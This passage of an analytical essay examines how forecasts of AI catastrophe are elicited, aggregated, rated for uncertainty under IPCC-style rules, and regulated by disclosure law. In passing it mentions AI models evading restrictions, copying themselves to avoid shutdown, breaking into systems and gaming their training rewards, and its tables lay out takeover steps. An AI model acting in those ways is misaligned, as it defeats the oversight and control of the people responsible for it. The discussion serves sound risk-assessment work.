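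Later work supports part of Cooke's case. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts and 580 test questions, and rejected the idea that differences between experts are just random. Performance weights improved point predictions by 65% compared with averaging the experts' medians. But combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved them by 46%, so organisers can get most of the benefit without testing the experts. Williams and colleagues compared several methods on one panel that was helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. SHELF did best, and Cooke's method and equal weights also beat the individual experts. One panel is too little evidence to prefer SHELF in general.

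The newest criticism is that Cooke's calibration score assumes test questions are independent, when they may be related. If one surprise affects many answers, a well-calibrated expert can look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a check that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

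A simple correction is to reduce *T* in proportion. If the 20 questions in the example are worth only 12 independent ones, Omar's calibration score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and his weight from 23% to 44%. This raises the combined estimate of the AI disaster's probability from 1.9% to 2.8%. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number is worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

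The answers to test questions about AI would probably be correlated, because the speed of AI progress affects so many of them. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on several AI tests at once. A panel tested during such a period would give extra weight to whoever had expected fast progress. Some of those people may understand AI better than their colleagues, but others may just be optimistic about technology and have taken the test when progress happened to be fast.

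### Test questions for an AI catastrophe

Colson and Cooke say that test questions should come from the experts' own field and be closely related to the quantity of interest. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their field. Good sources of questions include forthcoming reports and unpublished data. Williams and colleagues add that questions about the future are better than questions about the past.

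Each step towards an AI catastrophe suggests test questions, but they get further from the real subject as the argument goes on:

| Step | Possible test question | What the answer would not test |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds very capable AI | How long a software task will the best model complete next year? | Whether such skills add up to the ability to take over |
| It seeks power against people's wishes | In what share of trials will an unreleased model get round a restriction? | How a much more capable system would behave when it could win |
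| People fail to stop it | How long will companies take to notice when an AI agent breaks into their systems? | Whether people could contain a system that plans better than they do |
| Many people die | How many deaths will a specified outbreak or cyberattack cause? | Whether an AI could or would kill a tenth of humanity |

An expert who did well on the first row would deserve more weight on when very capable AI will arrive. That weight should not also apply to the last row, because someone can predict software well and know nothing about how societies survive disasters. One solution is to calculate a separate weight for each step, but this requires many more questions. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration.

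Expert judgement also has limits that no choice of questions can remove. Colson and Cooke report the view that it works best for things that people could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They say it is unsuitable in fields without relevant expertise or measurements, and that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. AI research has plenty of measurements, so AI catastrophe isn't beyond expert judgement altogether. But the outcome depends on how companies, governments and future AI systems behave, so by their reasoning the expertise to predict it may not exist.

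### Two camps look for the source of their disagreement

Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which took place in April and May 2023. Its sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. Its worried group had 11 experts, whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

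The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said these changes were not due to the arguments they had heard. The institute found some evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

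The two groups gave similar answers to some questions despite their different headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The groups differed mainly over speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

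The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things before being persuaded. The worried participants started from what happened to other species when more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived, and they were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. A protocol can reveal such assumptions, but it cannot score them.

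One of the best questions the two groups chose for testing their beliefs by 2030 was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

### Finding more informative questions

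*Value of information* measures how much a forecaster expects an answer to change their estimate. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance of extinction. They see a 10% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030, which would raise their estimate to 6%. If no accident happens, their estimate should fall to about 1.6%. The average change is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.8 percentage points

A more dramatic event might raise their estimate to 50%, but if they think it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the average change is about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers would learn more by watching for the accident.

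In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to write better questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers from these interviews into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters assessed. On average, the new questions that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on two forecasting sites.

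The most informative question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 without an effective response. On average, learning the answer was worth only 6.3% as much as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. For the best question from the forecasting sites, the figure was 0.28%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were eight forecasters, and the method was expensive. It is still useful for anyone who has to explain a probability, because a forecaster who can't build a full model can usually name two or three events that would change their mind.

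### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. The 272 experts, some directly invited and others self-nominated, came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take additional measures against the risk, and again assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

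Without additional measures, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The figure for false information was 12.8%. With pragmatic measures, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and no risk's figure fell below 5%.

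These numbers are far higher than the tournament's 0.01–0.35% for 2030, mainly because "catastrophe" had a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a $10 trillion loss, which is 100 times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting few deaths.

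A headline such as "272 experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" would be wrong for another reason. Experts estimated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number answering for each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Nor can a reader add the risks together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

but the risks overlap. The same AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for a combined probability.

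The Delphi rounds did not produce agreement on the probability of catastrophe, which matters most for this dispute and is where the experts disagreed most. Saeri and colleagues set a standard for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on the probabilities of harm. The published figures are means, not medians. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their panellists are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts.

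### What readers can check

Anyone can examine these problems because Saeri and colleagues published their definitions and data. A reader who distrusts the mean can calculate the median instead. The Forecasting Research Institute also released the anonymised forecasts and code from its adversarial collaboration. With Cooke's method, a reader can inspect the test questions and replace the weights. A requirement to follow a protocol and publish its records would therefore let outsiders check the question, the reasons and how the organisers combined the answers.

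A formal method would not show whether the final probability was right, a common problem even outside AI. Researchers later observed the quantities experts had estimated in only two of the 45 early studies of Cooke's method, and in none of the 33 later ones. For AI catastrophe, the best available substitute is the adversarial collaboration's forecasts about 2030. The institute leaves open how much those results should affect trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.

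Suppose a reader now trusts both camps equally, and so estimates the risk of existential catastrophe at about 10%. Suppose also that the 2030 results favour the worried camp by 9 to 1. If success at forecasting 2030 carries over fully to 2100, that estimate should rise to 18%. If there is only an even chance that it carries over at all, the estimate should rise to 14%. The reader would have to judge that chance without help from any of these protocols.

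## What the IPCC's rules for stating uncertainty achieved

Someone who says "10%" tells readers how probable an event is, but not how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, asks its authors to rate the evidence separately and to record how they judged it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules in four pages.

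### Rating the evidence and the probability

Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement, which is how widely scientists in the field accept the finding, as low, medium or high. Agreement can be low even when the evidence is consistent, for example when five small, badly designed studies all reach the same answer.

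Authors may use these ratings to choose a level of confidence, which can be very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but no formula connects them, and two teams could reach different levels from the same ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should publish only those ratings. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance.

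Likelihood is the IPCC's word for a probability, and authors can express it in these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give a full distribution or a narrower range, such as 90–95%, when they know enough. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. The term would suit Alexander's fair coin but not the one with an unknown bias.

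How much authors may publish depends on what they know:

| What the authors know | What they may publish |
|---|---|
| A. The processes are poorly known, or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement only |
| B. The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C. The order of magnitude | The same as for B |
| D. A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
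| E. The probability of an event | That probability, if confidence is high or very high |
| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution, if confidence is high or very high |

In every case, authors must give a traceable account, a description in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind the finding. It may include their standards of evidence, how they reconciled conflicting results and what they assumed. This is the third level on the five-level scale of disclosure, stated reasons, with a rating of the evidence added. Authors do not have to publish a model that others can recompute.

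The Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, contains a good example of such reasoning. It judged that warming by the end of the century, under a given path of emissions, was likely to be between 40% below and 60% above the average of the main climate models. If that average was 3°C, the range was 1.8–4.8°C. The assessment had results from several kinds of model, each with its own range, and no formula for merging them, so it used expert judgement for the last step, which a reader can dispute without disputing the physics. It made the upper side wider because models that included the carbon cycle showed it adding to the warming.

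### How the rules developed

In the IPCC's first two assessments, chapter teams described uncertainty in their own ways. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000. Revised guidance in 2005 defined confidence levels numerically, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance. An author who was 80% sure could therefore write either "high confidence" or "likely", and the IPCC's three working groups used different terms. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on reducing emissions used only evidence and agreement.

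In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after the discovery of an error in the 2007 assessment. The assessment had put a "very high" likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. Critics traced the claim back to its source and found no sound research behind it.

The council recommended that authors give a traceable account of their ratings and use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. It also said they should not use the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. These recommendations would rule out most p(doom) figures. The council still accepted subjective probabilities, but wanted the IPCC to obtain them through formal expert elicitation where practical.

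The 2010 note made a traceable account compulsory for every key finding and removed the numbers from the confidence scale. The IPCC used the note unchanged for its Sixth Assessment and appears to be using it for the Seventh, whose outlines member governments agreed in February 2025. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a February workshop and not endorsed by the panel, still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) mention that authors working on the Seventh Assessment's impacts volume receive training in uncertainty language, but do not name the guidance the training follows.

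### How authors used the scales

The likelihood terms have made it easier to follow how scientific opinion changes. In 2001 the IPCC said it was "likely" (at least 66%) that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" (at least 90%) in 2007, and in 2013 it said it was "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that human influence was the main cause. The later claim is slightly different, but readers can still see the minimum probability rise. They can't track Amodei's opinion this way across two of his interviews, because he did not define the event in either.

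Authors have been less consistent in choosing between the confidence and likelihood scales. In the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019, confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98% of the uncertainty language in the summaries for policymakers. In the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, a single chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms. Of the report's authors from the physical science group, who work with models that produce probabilities, 42% were on that chapter. Some of the difference therefore reflects the evidence, but some comes from what authors in each discipline are used to.

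Authors also disagree about what the scales mean. For example, the IPCC states that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year since 1979. Some authors take this to mean that their overall judgement is at least 90% sure that the decrease happened. Others take it as the result of a statistical analysis, and treat their trust in that analysis as a separate matter.

The second reading causes trouble when confidence is low. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, which is "very unlikely", and that a reader sees only an even chance that the model is sound. If the reader would put the risk at 30% without the model, the total is

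0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

which is no longer "very unlikely". The same doubt about a model that gives 95% might bring the total down to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%

or barely "likely". Low confidence has moved both estimates towards the middle. But a hurried legislator could easily take "very unlikely, low confidence" as doubly reassuring, because both terms sound small.

Helgeson and colleagues proposed in 2018 that authors tie their confidence to the width of the range they give. From the same evidence, a team might have low confidence that a risk is between 3% and 8% but high confidence that it is between 0.5% and 30%. This would suit forecasts of AI catastrophe well, because a forecaster could make a reliable statement without claiming precision.

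A more serious problem with copying the IPCC is that weakly supported findings were fairly common in the chapters of its special reports but rare in the summaries, which far more people read. Governments approve each summary line by line, and one author explained that they can reasonably ask why scientists are reporting findings they have low confidence in. The written rules, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, allow such findings in areas of major concern if authors carefully explain why they are including them. An AI report that followed the IPCC's practice instead of these rules might leave out the possibility of extinction.

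The traceable account has its own weakness. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch et al., 2026) argues that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a process that others could repeat. It recommends basing ratings on systematic reviews, which search the literature by a stated method and assess the quality of each study. Some contributors to the 2019 reports also added their uncertainty terms only after writing most of the text, so those ratings, even if honest, did little to shape the conclusions.

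Outside review makes up for some of this. For the IPCC's special report on cities, 1,365 experts sent 32,278 comments on the first full draft. Authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes both the comments and the replies. The quality of the reasoning therefore depends on thousands of hours of unpaid criticism as well as on the duty to explain. A law that copied only the duty would leave out much of what makes the IPCC's reasoning good.

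### What readers make of the terms

In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the likelihood terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the official ones and helped them tell the terms apart. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, published the same year, cautions that attaching numbers to words may not always add much clarity.

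These experiments used statements about climate, and readers may react differently to statements about extinction. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret a likelihood term partly by how bad the outcome seems. "Very unlikely" might reassure one reader but alarm another because officials had mentioned extinction at all. Printing the number would at least show both readers what the author meant.

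The IPCC's terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would count as "very unlikely". The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and Thorstad's 0.00002% for existential catastrophe by 2070 would both be "exceptionally unlikely", though the first is 19,000 times the second. If both were risks of everyone dying, and a life is worth $10 million, halving the larger risk would be worth $19,000 a person and halving the smaller one would be worth $1. Anyone using these terms for AI catastrophe would need several more for probabilities below 1%, or would have to give the numbers.

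### "More than 10%" under the IPCC's rules

Hubinger was posting on social media, not writing for the IPCC, so he broke no rule. Translating his statement shows what an IPCC-style requirement would demand of a number like his:

| Field | What can go in it |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills all humans |
| Period | The decade to September 2036 |
| Conditions | Not stated, such as whether governments act |
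| Evidence | Limited: tests of present AI models, incidents involving them, and arguments about more capable systems |
| Agreement | Low: most AI researchers' answers to a related question fell between 0% and 70% |
| Confidence | None, because evidence is limited and agreement is low |
| Likelihood | None, because confidence would have to be high or very high |
| Traceable account | Partial: his posts and his 2025 essay give reasons, but do not connect them to the 10% |

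The evidence and agreement ratings are judgements, and Hubinger might dispute them. He could argue that the evidence is at least medium because AI agents have already broken into outside systems. But those incidents involve present AI, so they are only indirect evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Medical researchers use a rating system called GRADE, which the IPCC workshop paper describes as complementary to the 2010 note, and it marks evidence down for being indirect, as when a drug trial on adults has to guide the treatment of children. Even a medium rating would not give the high confidence that the rules require for a probability.

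An IPCC author could therefore write only something like "AI could kill all humans by September 2036 (limited evidence, low agreement)", followed by an explanation of how this might happen and what signs to watch for. That is more honest about the evidence than "more than 10%", but a reader would not learn whether the author thinks the risk is one in a million or one in two. Someone deciding whether a safety law is worth $5,000 a person needs to know that.

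IPCC authors sometimes publish a probability with less than high confidence, provided they say so. The Fifth Assessment, for example, gave "likely" ranges for sea level rise with medium confidence. Hubinger could likewise have written "more than 10% (very low confidence)", so that readers would know both his estimate and how little to rely on it.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) report some consensus among specialists in risk analysis that assessors should publish a probability together with a rating of the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. A careful assessor with little data would get a "weak" rating, but could still have done better work than someone with plenty of data who hid their assumptions. Wilson and colleagues also suggest stating a range instead of a single probability. Hubinger might then have written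 "10–40%, weak knowledge", which would have supplied the missing upper end. Publishing a range with a knowledge rating seems a better rule for AI catastrophe than banning numbers whenever confidence is low, since low confidence is normal on this subject and people still have to make decisions.

An assessor reporting a panel's results can have very high confidence that LEAP's experts gave a median of 2% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, but very low confidence that 2% is right. An official who quotes the survey's sample size in support of the 2% is mistaking evidence of what experts believe for evidence that they are right.

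### Rating each step separately

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider rating a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. They had in mind severe effects that are nearly certain if the cause occurs, even when the cause itself is doubtful. Hubinger's worry can be divided in this way:

| Step | Evidence | Agreement | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
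| Companies build superintelligence by September 2036 | Medium | Medium | Measurements show rapid progress, but forecasters differ on how far it will go |
| It pursues goals that its developers did not intend | Limited | Low | Present models sometimes evade restrictions, but nobody has tested a superintelligence |
| It kills everyone | Limited | Low | The case rests on arguments and scenarios |

Another assessor might rate agreement on the first step as low, but few would rate the last step above the first. A bare 10% hides the difference between steps, and so does a single rating for the whole chain. The table needs no probabilities, so a forecaster who thinks numbers for each step are misleading could still fill it in. It also shows where new research would help most. For example, better measurements of AI progress would strengthen the evidence in the first row but add almost nothing to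 the last.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably argue that the later steps are close to certain once somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. If so, AI catastrophe is the kind of case Mastrandrea and colleagues had in mind, and Yudkowsky and Soares should defend high ratings for the second and third rows. Most other forecasters would not give those ratings, and a table like this would show the difference.

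### Warnings in words

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within the next three years, *Forbes Australia* reported. He worried that training rewards AI models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He specified an event, a deadline and a reason, but "high risk" is on neither of the IPCC's scales and could mean that a takeover is probable or that a small chance of it is alarming.

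His other statements do not make clear which he meant, so a reader could still take "high risk" to mean 15% or 70%. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover with many or most people dead at 10–20%, which the IPCC would call "unlikely". The forecast he later gave Patel was about how soon AI could be powerful enough to seize power, not whether it would.

A rule that covered only numbers would apply to Hubinger but not to Christiano. The IPCC's rules avoid this problem because authors must give a traceable account of every key finding, whether they express it as a percentage, a level of confidence or a plain statement of fact. They can't escape the requirement by replacing a number with a vague adjective. This works only because the IPCC decides what counts as a key finding in its own reports, and nobody could do that for everything people say in public about AI.

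The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, since experts from many countries write it for governments. Its 2025 edition reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The 2026 edition also describes the disagreement in words. In the IPCC's terms this is a finding of low agreement, and publishing it without a probability fits the 2010 rules. But the 2025 edition did not say what range of probabilities "likely" meant, or how many experts held each view. Adding a table that defines such terms and a rating for the evidence would take little work, and would let governments see whether the experts' views or the evidence had changed between editions.

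### Where the comparison with climate fails

Climate scientists can test their models against temperature records and the known physics of gases and heat. Research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. AI researchers have measured what present systems can do, but they have no comparable theory that connects these measurements with the behaviour of a superintelligence. When an IPCC team reports medium confidence, it has usually compared many studies of the same quantity. Few studies estimate the probability that AI kills everyone, and most are surveys of opinion.

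Climate scientists also have far more research to draw on. Each year they now publish about as many studies on climate change as the IPCC's first four assessments covered in total, according to the IPCC workshop paper. AI research is growing quickly too, but little of it estimates the chance of harm. Wilson and colleagues examined 21 metrics that researchers commonly use to judge whether AI hiring tools are fair, and found that only one could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the time, researchers reported results without any estimate of how much they might vary. Data on hiring are plentiful, so the difficulty of predicting superintelligence doesn't explain this habit of ignoring uncertainty.

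The agreement rating is also harder to apply to a p(doom). IPCC authors work in teams and judge what a whole scientific field thinks. A p(doom) is usually one person's estimate, and that person can rate the evidence but needs a survey or literature review to rate agreement. Hubinger could reasonably have said "my own estimate, which many researchers would dispute", and a requirement on individuals should not ask for much more than that.

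The IPCC's treatment of human choices transfers better to AI forecasts. Nobody can calculate how much carbon dioxide governments will allow people to emit, so the IPCC projects warming separately for several emissions paths. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress follow the same pattern. Forecasters could likewise publish two probabilities of AI catastrophe, one if companies continue as they are and one if governments restrict superintelligence.

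The rules would also exclude forecasts by AI models, such as AIRO's. The IPCC workshop paper lists rating confidence and likelihood among the things AI cannot do, partly because language models tend to be overconfident. That claim already looks too strong, given how well AI systems have since done against superforecasters. The paper's objection about transparency is more likely to last, because nobody can fully trace how a language model reached its answer, and a company may change the model before anyone can repeat the forecast.

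An IPCC report takes three to four years to write. If experts had started one on the day of Christiano's speech, they would have finished about when his three-year forecast ran out, or up to a year later. A forecaster can write a traceable account of a single estimate much faster, and others can criticise it within days, but this work would lack the reviewers, published replies and common training that IPCC authors rely on.

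## Who could be required to disclose what

Several institutions control part of what people publish about AI, though nobody controls all of it the way the IPCC controls its own reports. Legislatures can regulate companies, editors can refuse articles, and governments can decide what evidence their officials may use.

### What AI companies already have to disclose

The closest existing duties fall on large AI companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how the makers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by its drafting chairs on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, but the obligations are binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to comply in some other way.

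California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the EU code with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the New York amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

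| | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | "Systemic" risks from the company's model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Must the company estimate a probability? | Yes, but a word such as "unlikely" is enough | No |
| What the public sees | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | Summaries of the company's risk assessments and their results |
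| What only officials see | The full report on each model | Summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally |

These texts cover a company's assessment of its own models, and none requires anyone to publish a probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times the American threshold of 50 people. Neither state's law requires anyone to calculate the combined risk across companies, which can be much higher than the risk from any one model. If 20 models each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.5%.

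The EU code comes closest to requiring a general forecast in its rules on timelines. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions. This forecast covers what future AI could do, but not whether a catastrophe would follow. The company must also describe the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. Regulators at the EU's AI Office see all of this, while the public gets a summary from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

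SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies to verbal reassurances as well as alarming numbers. A company could be breaking the law if it publicly called the risk from its new model negligible after its own staff had put it at 10%. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s New AI Law, Does* objects that companies will find it safest not to mention catastrophic risk at all.

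That worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, but large developers must publish their risk summaries, so they can't stay completely silent. The penalties are also modest. California's maximum is $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

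### What American law on compelled speech would allow

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto on his licence plate. A law requiring Hubinger to attach an explanation to his post would also force a private person to speak, and on a much more disputed subject. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a law and to use the least restrictive means. The law would very likely fail because officials who distrust a bare "10%" can ignore it or publish their own analysis instead.

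Governments have more freedom to regulate advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". But a disclosure can be an accurate number and still fail that test. In *Riley* (1988), the court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics display notices about services they did not provide, including state-funded abortions.

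The later case closest to AI risk reports is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in August 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state had required online businesses to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The judges held that this probably violated the First Amendment, because it made businesses "opine" on a controversial question and then act as censors. Keeping the reports confidential did not change the result, since a law can compel speech even if only the government hears it.

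The judges contrasted this with a duty to count the privacy requests a company receives, which involves only facts. They added that making businesses measure and disclose certain other risks from their services "might not create a problem". Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, nevertheless expects the decision to help overturn other laws that require risk assessments, including laws on AI. If Goldman is right, many laws could be affected, because 18 of the 20 state privacy laws counted by the National Law Review require some kind of risk assessment. The Ninth Circuit's March ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) did not settle the question, because that appeal concerned other parts of the California law. The reporting duty remained blocked.

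A dispute about climate reporting raises the same question. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025) explains that business groups argued that both laws compel speech on controversial policy. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk reports during the appeal but not the emissions reports. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the one-page order gave no reasons. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026), the judges at a January hearing explored how to separate standardised facts from narratives that depend on judgement.

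If courts draw the line there, a state could probably make an AI company publish its safety test results and name the outside evaluators who took part. That is not certain, because a federal judge blocked a duty to publish usage figures in a separate case about children's social media feeds. Summaries of risk assessments, as in SB 53, are harder to defend than test results because they involve more judgement, though it helps that they concern physical harm from the company's own product rather than children's exposure to particular kinds of speech. A duty to publish a probability that AI will kill everyone would be the hardest to defend because the probability, though a number like a tonnage of carbon dioxide, is also an opinion on a controversial question.

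### What employers, funders and editors could require

Private institutions can ask for more than an American legislature can, because people can choose whether to deal with them. An AI company could require its staff, as a condition of employment, to explain any probability they publish. That power would be dangerous because the company could use it to discourage warnings. It would be better to give employees a confidential way to explain themselves, so that an employee could publish "10%" and show a regulator the secret test results behind it. Under the European Commission's code, one sign of a company's healthy attitude to risk is that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

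A funder can make disclosure a condition of a grant. The Forecasting Research Institute would need to do little extra work to comply, because it already publishes its questions and methods. A researcher working alone might need weeks to build a full model, so a funder should also accept a short written explanation.

Journals can refuse a paper that doesn't define the event or describe the method. The author might then publish it elsewhere, and the journal would have to find reviewers who understand both AI and forecasting. A newspaper would need to add about one sentence. An editor could insist on "Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go 'really, really badly', but did not say what that meant or by when." A rule like this would have kept the words "more than" in reports of Hubinger's 10%. Editors would have to adopt it voluntarily, because a law on what American newspapers must print beside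 a number would raise the same First Amendment problem as a law aimed at Hubinger.

### Rules for official analysis

Governments have the most freedom when they regulate their own use of evidence. In the United States, intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. For each major judgement, they must state how likely the event is, how confident they are and why they are uncertain. They must separate evidence from assumptions and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they list signs that would change their minds. If they have covered the subject before, they say whether their view has changed.

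The directive defines seven bands of probability. For example, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. The same words mean different things in IPCC reports, where "likely" starts at 66%, so an official who reads both needs the numbers. The lowest band is 1–5%, so the directive has no term for the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the adversarial collaboration.

The directive bars intelligence analysts from putting a level of confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were confused when analysts did so. Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, which is good advice for people estimating the probability of AI catastrophe too. Reviewers grade intelligence reports against the directive's standards, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019)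 criticises the scale they use. Checking that an explanation exists is easier than grading its quality.

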